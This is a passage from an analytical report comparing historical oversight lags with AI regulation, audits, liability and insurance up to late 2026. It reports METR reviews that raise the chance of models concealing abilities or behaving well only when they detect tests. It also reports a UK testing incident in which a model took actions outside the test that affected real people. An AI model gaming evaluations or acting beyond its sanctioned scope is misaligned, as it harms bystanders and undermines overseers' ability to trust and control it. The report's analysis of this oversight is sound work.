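Agreement took 152 of the 205 years, or about three-quarters, but this result depends on what people had to notice. A pedestrian's death in 1899 showed that cars could kill, but it didn't show that a different steering column would save drivers. If the public first noticed the danger of car design when Nader's book appeared in 1965, noticing took 69 years and agreeing took one. Enron's collapse in 2001 may also be a better date than the Equity Funding scandal of 1973 for when people noticed weak controls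 over company accounts. With these two changes, noticing takes 138 of the 205 years and agreeing takes 58.

Leaded petrol is a clearer example of slow agreement. The European Environment Agency dates the early warnings about its danger to the public to 1922–1925, the first awkward questions in the US Congress to 1966, and the phase-down to 1977–1995. More than 50 years passed between the warnings and the start of the phase-down. Doctors and officials still had much to learn about lead, but they did not need a disaster to show them that it might be dangerous.

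The nine-year figure for building capacity does not depend on when anyone noticed the harm, but it is probably too low because it counts only laws that worked. Congress had already passed a weak steamboat law in 1838, and if the agreement is dated from that law, building capacity took 15 years. After the 1884 law, New York took five years to start burying its wires on a large scale. The trading audit trail took eight years from the final rule to the first brokers' reports, and another four to complete.

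Research on American rulemaking covers part of this last stage. Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the legislature?*, matched nearly 350 laws with the Interior Department's later draft rules. Their essay in The Regulatory Review, *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), reports that the median wait for a draft was just over a year when Congress expressly ordered a rule and many years when it granted broader discretion. Hearings before the law passed and deadlines written into it also made a response more likely.

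These findings come from one department, and Congress may order a rule mainly when the task is simple or the agency is ready. Yackee and Yackee found that only 63 percent of laws that ordered a rule led to one, compared with 36 percent of laws that only allowed it. According to *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, federal agencies missed more than 1,400 legal deadlines between 1995 and 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that where Congress sets no deadline, the general law on agency procedure requires only that an agency act "within a reasonable time".

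A rule still has to be put into practice after it is published. *Implementation Lags* (Hocherman, 2026) tracks four European directives on plastics and waste through three later steps: the European Commission's follow-up work, the passage of national laws, and implementation in practice. A similar record for older technologies would show how much time passed between the publication of a rule and the first real inspection under it.

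Public attention may help less when the remedy is complicated. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a study of how quickly American states adopt policies, found that a policy's complexity weakened or reversed the effect of its prominence on that speed, although results varied considerably between datasets. The crash of May 2010 fits this pattern. It drew the same public attention to trading halts and to the more complicated audit trail, but the halts took five weeks and the audit trail took 14 years.

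### Have lags become shorter?

The ten cases do not support the view, implied by Margan's version of the pacing problem, that recent technologies leave regulators further behind than industrial ones did. They also do not support the rival view that governments have learned from experience and now respond faster.

The four cases that began before 1896 took 3, 9, 41 and 41 years to reach an enforced rule, a median of 25. The six later cases have a median of 30.5 years. The rank correlation between start date and lag is about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that every later technology had a longer lag. The slight increase in the median depends on the start date for computing, which is disputed. If computing starts with the IBM personal computer of 1981 instead of the first business computers of 1951, the later median falls to 16.5 years, below the median for the earlier cases.

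Comparisons that include very recent technologies are biased toward shorter lags. A technology first sold in 1990 could have a completed lag of at most 36 years by 2026, so it could not match the slowest cases in the table. A study that includes only new technologies that already have rules selects the ones that were regulated quickly.

There is better evidence that laws now spread faster between states. LaCombe, Tolbert and Mossberger (2021), in *Information and Policy Innovation in U.S. States*, report that some researchers have found states becoming more innovative over time, and that others credit digital communication. Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, suggested that one state's law makes the next one easier because legislators fear unexpected consequences, and a supporter can calm them by pointing to a similar state where the law works. This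 reassurance is available only after some state has passed the law, so it could speed up the law's spread without shortening the wait for the first state to act.

The liability and privacy laws described earlier do not show even the faster spread. Workers' compensation laws reached 42 states within ten years of 1911, while breach notification laws took 15 years after 2003 to reach all 50. The comparison is uneven because the last few states are often the slowest, but it gives no sign of a large speedup.

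### How far the estimate moves

The medians come from ten cases but only six technologies. Electricity and cars each appear twice and computing appears three times, so the cases are not independent. The median lag before an enforced rule is 30.5 years across all ten cases, 21 years if we count only the quickest institution for each technology, and 41 years if we count only the slowest.

Nine of the ten cases are American. France regulated boilers in 1823, 30 years before the United States had enforced rules for steamboats, and Germany introduced workers' compensation 27 years before most American states began to. If we measure those two lags from the American start dates to the French and German dates, and assume that both countries enforced their laws at once, the median falls to 17 years. Correcting for slow American government in general would require a consistent ranking of countries.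 Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, found none when they compared the years in which countries banned products such as leaded petrol, asbestos and the pesticide DDT. A country that was early with one ban was not reliably early with another, and rich countries often did not act first.

The technologies compared here were chosen because they gained oversight after a delay, which leaves out two kinds of case. Some technologies may have harmed people for decades without ever being subject to an enforced rule. Others had oversight from the beginning. Congress put nuclear energy under government control in 1946, for example, before the first large American nuclear plant for civilian electricity opened in 1957. The sample is so small that adding two cases of either kind moves the median lag by about ten years.

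The table shows the median lag in years after each change.

| Change | First rule | Enforced rule | Settled regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 30.5 | 48.5 |
| Quickest institution for each technology | 9.5 | 21 | 44 |
| Slowest institution for each technology | 15.5 | 41 | 45.5 |
| French boiler rules and German compensation | 12.5 | 17 | Not calculated |
| Computing starts in 1981 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
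| Two added cases still waiting after 75 years | 18 | 40 | 53 |
| Two added cases with oversight before first sale | 9.5 | 21 | 44 |

The estimated median lag from first commercial use is therefore about 3 to 18 years to a first rule, 17 to 41 years to an enforced rule and 27 to 53 years to a settled regime. These ranges show how much the medians move when one change is made to the analysis at a time. They are not forecasts for the next technology, and single cases in the main table run from 3 to 72 years for an enforced rule.

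The lag looks very different when counted from mass use. Seven of the ten cases have a date by which about half of American homes had electricity, a car or a computer. In all seven, the first rule came before that date, and the median enforced rule came ten years before it. Half of homes is a late threshold for a technology that businesses adopted first. Even so, the result shows that oversight can take about 30 years and still usually arrive before mass use.

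The gap between a first rule and an enforced rule is the difference between two end dates, so it does not depend on the start date. The ten gaps are 0, 2, 3, 5, 12, 16, 24, 27, 30 and 67 years, with a median of 14. Choosing different end dates could change a gap, as it would if early speed limits counted as enforced rules for cars. Half the cases had a binding rule at least 16 years before the rule counted as enforced, so a new law is weak evidence that effective oversight is close.

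The lag for electrical safety is still short when measured from other starting dates. Enforced rules came 3 to 9 years after first commercial use. Steamboats had no enforced rules until 37 years after even their first deadly explosion, and car design had none until 43 years after cars came into mass use. Insurers acted before public officials on wiring and factory boilers, but not on steamboats.

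## AI rules, audits and liability up to December 2026

AI has no single date of first commercial use, because companies sold software that read handwriting or scored loan applications decades before today's chatbots. The lags below start on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because that release brought general-purpose AI to the public and the newest laws mostly concern models of that kind. ChatGPT was free at first, so a stricter reading of "first commercial use" would choose June 2020, when OpenAI began offering other companies access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, as its first commercial product. That choice would add about two and a half years to every lag.

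### The EU AI Act and its moving deadlines

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal dealt mainly with "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but legislators added these duties during the negotiations. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year. Its duties were to begin in stages up to August 2027.

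In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Legislators took eight months to postpone the Act's central part, compared with 38 months to pass the Act. The table shows the main changes.

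| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans added |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

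The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of both the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and inspectors have little to check the company against. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025.

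Europe had therefore agreed on a law before it could carry it out. In the historical cases, building capacity seemed to take little time compared with reaching agreement, but that comparison included only laws that eventually worked. Late standards may not fully explain the delay. Many companies wanted one, and the Commission presented the amendment as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation.

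Under the amendment, if a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can also keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Similar exemptions for old equipment can make a safety rule spread only as fast as factories replace their machines. AI developers revise their products much more often than mill owners replaced machines, so this exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to avoid calling a change significant.

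Legislators could also act quickly when they already had a bill they could use. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people without their consent. About seven months later, the July amendment banned AI systems that make such images, including systems whose makers did not intend this use but failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

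### Penalties so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), notes that the amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. No fine under the Act appears to be on public record, although the Act's first bans have applied since February 2025.

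Regulators have penalized AI companies under older laws. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. The same authority fined the maker of the chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission reached a $193,000 settlement in 2024 with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". As in early prosecutions of computer fraud, existing laws covered only part of the new problem. Regulators could use data protection law to make OpenAI explain how it used personal data, but that law did not require any official to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

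China's rules specifically for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies had to register public chatbots with the government, and several had approval by the end of that month. If registration counts as enforcement, as Sweden's licenses for computer registers did, the lag from ChatGPT's release to enforcement was nine months. However, the Chinese rules mainly controlled what chatbots tell the public, so they show that a government can act quickly on a harm it already polices. They are weaker evidence of how soon anyone can check for newer dangers.

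### Three American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. On 29 September 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required annual outside audits from January 2026.

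New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed by the Illinois General Assembly, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to act and the first to require audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but does not require a safety framework or an audit until a year later.

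The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would fall outside that definition, even if the total were larger.

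Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. That is plausible for the duty to publish a framework. The argument applies less to supervision, since all three laws let developers decide what their frameworks contain.

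The penalties are also small. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European Union's maximum is 3 percent.

New York and Illinois cannot have penalized anyone yet, and no penalty under California's law appears to be on public record. In February 2026, however, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Before companies were legally required to follow their frameworks, such a breach would only have broken a promise. But the group could judge OpenAI only from what the company had published, which falls far short of an inspection.

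### Federal orders and a voluntary accord

In October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was arguably the first binding federal rule on general-purpose AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. In May 2025 Trump signed the narrower Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

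Much of the federal effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use federal funding as leverage. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois passed AI laws anyway. Congress could still override these laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill by the AI company Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law.

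On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as telling companies to police themselves.

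The accord does not end the oversight lag if a first rule is defined as a binding requirement. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a different test, which the accord also fails. A response would count only if it did something substantive, such as changing an enforceable duty, opening a formal review or paying for help to those affected, so public statements alone would not count. The accord could still matter if companies let auditors in sooner than the law requires.

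### What an Illinois auditor will check

The audits that Illinois will require from January 2028 resemble the tests of accounting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each year an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety framework, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and not copy them. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

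The law therefore requires auditors to check whether a company kept its commitments, not whether its model is safe. If a framework sets a threshold too high, a company could pass its audit while running a serious risk. Steamboat inspectors after 1852 tested safety more directly, failing a boiler if it leaked, whatever its owner had promised.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The phrase comes from accounting, where it refers to a specific body of rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI work. Liu's comparison of existing instruments shows that such standards support a company's internal processes, and that following a good process does not prove that a particular model is harmless. Accountants did not write their first standard on computers until 1974,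 even though they already had a profession, a standards body and centuries of practice in checking books.

New York City has already shown how an audit law can fail. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring software to commission a yearly independent check for bias and publish the results. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. The law let employers judge whether their software was covered, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Illinois should find it easier to notice a missing audit, because its law covers only a handful of very large developers, but judging the quality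 of an audit will be harder.

### What METR could and could not establish

Outside reviewers began work without waiting for these laws. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own, meaning actions in pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In February and March 2026, METR ran a wider trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

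Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the company's later assessments, argues from a chain of eight claims that the risk from misalignment was low. Three of the claims are that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm if some misalignment existed. The report admits that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass.

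In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

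The review was a useful check because the public could not have told from the company's report alone if the withheld evidence had contradicted it. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report, so they examined the argument without independently testing the models or the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An agreement based on the models' limited abilities also has to be reconsidered whenever the company builds a stronger model.

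Evaluators who test models directly can run out of tasks hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these results, and said it would need more sufficiently difficult tasks to do so. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on other evidence, including a small amount that Anthropic supplied.

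Better access has helped. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. On 5 November METR published a second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes such thresholds itself, and its August report describes a change to the one for automated research.

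Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Financial auditors also keep their clients' records confidential. Investors still rely on them because a regulator can inspect their work and punish bad audits, which nobody yet does for AI evaluators.

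Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties. Illinois's law forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer, but only requires the auditor to disclose other conflicts.

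Gyges is right that a reviewer whom the company can dismiss is not a regulator. The reviews still have some value, because METR has published criticism that was awkward for Anthropic. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. The company's power to end the reviews would matter most in a serious dispute, when it would have the strongest reason to do so.

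### Government testers and the supply of auditors

Britain founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, without giving it legal power to demand access to models. On 4 August 2026, the institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, reported an incident during one of its own tests. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as they normally did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed its practice on internet access. The test uncovered behavior the public needed to know about, but it also showed that government testers are still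 learning to work safely.

No public count of qualified AI auditors seems to exist, and no body licenses them. The known teams are small. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In Europe, only organizations designated by national authorities may carry out the outside assessments that some high-risk systems need. This arrangement was set up late, which was one reason for postponing the AI Act's duties.

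AI companies compete with auditors for the same experts, as early electrical firms did for engineers. Few auditors may be needed if the rules cover only a few developers. The harder problem for auditors is understanding each new model before the company replaces it.

### Liability: one European law survives and another does not

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive. It would have made it easier for people to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. For instance, a court could have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the system's harmful output. Governments and legislators could not agree, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

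The European Union kept a broader law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted on 23 October 2024. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It classifies software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If an AI system in a medical device misreads a scan and a patient is injured, the patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to hand over evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume this when the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

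The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses, so it does not help someone unfairly rejected by hiring software. The abandoned proposal would have helped with some of those claims.

American courts have had to apply older doctrines to AI. The most important early ruling came from a federal trial court in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

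The ruling recalls *MacPherson v. Buick*, which came from New York's highest court, but it is a trial court's preliminary ruling that no other judge has to follow. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal court will not review it. As with cars, settlements can long delay a precedent that other courts must follow. In August 2025, a California family had also sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son.

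Other claims have produced mixed results:

- In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors.
- In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system. The jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the accident, and $200 million of the award was punitive.
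- In September 2025 a judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

These cases show that companies can face large bills under general law before legislatures act, as employers did before workers' compensation, although the largest sum in the list concerns copyright and did not make any model safer. State legislators could also reduce companies' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected developers who published certain safety documents from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Victims of ordinary carelessness would have borne the loss, much as factory workers did under the old defenses. The law that Illinois enacted in July creates no new right to sue but leaves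 existing rights in place.

### Insurers exclude some AI risks and price others

Many businesses had AI cover without knowing it, because their general liability policies did not mention AI. Insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional wording that insurers can add to standard American business policies to exclude injuries and losses caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for some of its other policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked state regulators for permission to use such exclusions.

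Insurers had similarly stopped covering steamboat explosions by 1842. Under an exclusion, a business carries the risk itself, which may make it more careful, but nobody inspects anything as a result. Victims are also worse off if the business cannot pay. Insurers particularly fear that one faulty AI model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas a boiler explosion damaged one site.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, the reinsurer that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published a standard for AI agents, with audits against it and insurance for companies that pass. This is close to Hartford's original approach. But Hartford's inspectors could compare thousands of similar boilers, whereas AI insurers have few past losses to learn from,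 and a developer may change its model several times during a one-year policy.

### AI's lag beside the historical range

The table compares the lags for AI with the historical lags, in years. The historical figures count from first commercial use, so the GPT-3 column is the closer comparison. "At least" marks a censored case, with the lag counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Institution and end date | From ChatGPT, November 2022 | From GPT-3, June 2020 | Historical median (range) |
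|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | | | |
| First rule: EU AI Act adopted, June 2024 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 (−3 to 27) |
| Enforced rule: none yet | At least 4.0 | At least 6.5 | 30.5 (9 to 72) |
| **Audit** | | | |
| First rule: Illinois law signed, July 2026 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 23 (one case) |
| Enforced rule: none yet | At least 4.0 | At least 6.5 | 53 (one case) |
| **Liability and insurance** | | | |
| First rule: EU product liability directive adopted, October 2024 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 17 (1 to 20) |
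| Enforced rule: none yet | At least 4.0 | At least 6.5 | 20 (3 to 41) |

These entries leave out China's registration system and New York City's hiring audits. Including them would shorten the lags for regulation and audit. The entries also leave out penalties under older general laws. The Florida chatbot ruling does not count as an enforced rule here because it binds nobody outside the case, whereas *MacPherson*, which counted for cars, bound the lower courts of a large state. Counting the Florida ruling would make the liability lag 2.5 years from ChatGPT.

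AI oversight produced its first rules faster than most of the precedents did. This holds even if only American laws count, since SB 53 became law in California 2.8 years after ChatGPT's release and 5.3 years after GPT-3's. The rules came quickly partly because the European Commission was already working on the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the law on defective products only needed an update.

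Nine of the ten historical cases had no enforced rule at the age AI is now, so the lack of enforced AI rules does not yet show that oversight is slow. If Europe's duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027 and officials enforce them at once, the lag will be 5.0 years from the release of ChatGPT or 7.5 from that of GPT-3, shorter than in all but one of those cases. However, the start date has already been delayed once, by 16 months, because the necessary standards and authorities were not in place, and these still have to be ready by the new date. Passing laws early has given governments more time to set them up, but there is no good evidence so far that they are doing so faster than their predecessors did.

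A settled regime is further away. The European Union rewrote parts of the AI Act about two years after it entered into force, and relaxed a staff-training duty that had applied for less than 18 months. Even if today's rules never changed again, they would not count as settled until 2036.

AI oversight compares least favorably with the historical cases when timing is measured from mass use. In the seven historical cases with a date for mass use, the median enforced rule came ten years before half of American homes had the technology. A July 2025 AP-NORC poll found that 60 percent of American adults had used AI to look for information. By that measure, AI is already like car design and computerized accounts, where enforcement came only after most people were using the technology.

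## Economic models of how fast to deploy when oversight is behind

How much use goes unchecked before oversight arrives depends on how fast the technology spreads. If use doubles every d years and oversight takes L years to arrive, use grows by a factor of 2 to the power L/d in the meantime. With a ten-year lag, use grows by a factor of 4 if it doubles every five years and by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year. Cutting the lag to five years reduces these factors to 2 and 32.

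No technology's use keeps doubling for long. If 1 percent of firms use it at the start and that share doubles every year, every firm would be using it in less than seven years. Harm also need not grow in proportion to use. American roads became much safer per mile as traffic grew, whereas insurers fear that one faulty AI model could lead to many claims at once.

The illustration cannot show whether anyone should slow a technology down, because slower use also delays the benefits. Economists have modeled that choice, but their results depend on their assumptions, and none of the models estimates how long oversight takes to arrive.

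### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector still using it suffers damage each year from then on, and some sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

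Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely:

Yearly change in μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should switch a sector to the new technology when:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (r − g) + (D − N) / (r − G)]

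N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The left side is the gain from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. A stuck sector would lose the old technology's output forever and suffer damage that exceeds what the new technology produces.

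As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so sectors switch to it one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If they all switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them unable to switch back.

In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year. The table applies their formula to these figures for two growth rates of the new technology.

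| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Best share of sectors using it, at 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors using it, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With faster growth, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last should switch later, after almost 60 years instead of a little over 40. The last sectors should wait longer because damage grows along with the technology, and because permanent damage matters much more than a short delay when future output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by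 3.8 percent.

This result is fragile because 3.8 percent is so close to 4 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent and everything else unchanged, full adoption would be best after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 years for the slower one, so the faster technology would no longer finish later.

The result also depends on how harm grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed that if damage stays fixed as the technology improves, faster growth always calls for faster adoption. The same holds for sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. They argue that growing damage is the better assumption for AI, which is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation but less so for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

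They also leave out risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected gain to avoid a large loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models scenarios of growth and human extinction, found results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. The 40- and 60-year figures therefore illustrate a mechanism. They measure how long society should take to adopt a technology, not how long institutions take to catch up with it.

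### Why firms adopt too soon, and limits by sector

A firm follows the same rule as the planner but counts only the damage it will bear itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a sector whose damage is four times its output bears half of that damage, and more harmful sectors bear a smaller share of theirs. With 2.6 percent growth, firms in 92 percent of sectors would then be using the technology after 30 years, compared with an optimal 29 percent.

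Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation, even if the harm to democracy is enormous. A tax on use could correct the order if each sector's rate equaled the expected damage its firms ignore. A single rate for all sectors can only slow adoption.

When officials cannot tax each sector separately, they can let low-damage sectors choose freely whether to use the technology and bar the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox", although the term more often means a supervised trial with a few users. They prove that some version of it is better than leaving firms alone whenever firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. Combining it with a tax is better still.

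Officials would need to know in advance which sectors could suffer the most damage. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing the risks of advanced AI, points out that Acemoglu and Lensman's framework does not cover learning about the size of the damage, and raises the possibility of a regulator greatly overestimating a catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman reply in effect that regulators already make such judgments, citing the European Union's list of high-risk uses.

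A more serious problem for technologies without oversight is that someone has to enforce the restriction from the first day, but in the historical cases the median wait for an enforced rule was about 30 years. Europe's list does not solve this problem either, because it mostly sets conditions on high-risk uses instead of barring them, and those conditions do not apply yet.

### When people learn about harm only through use

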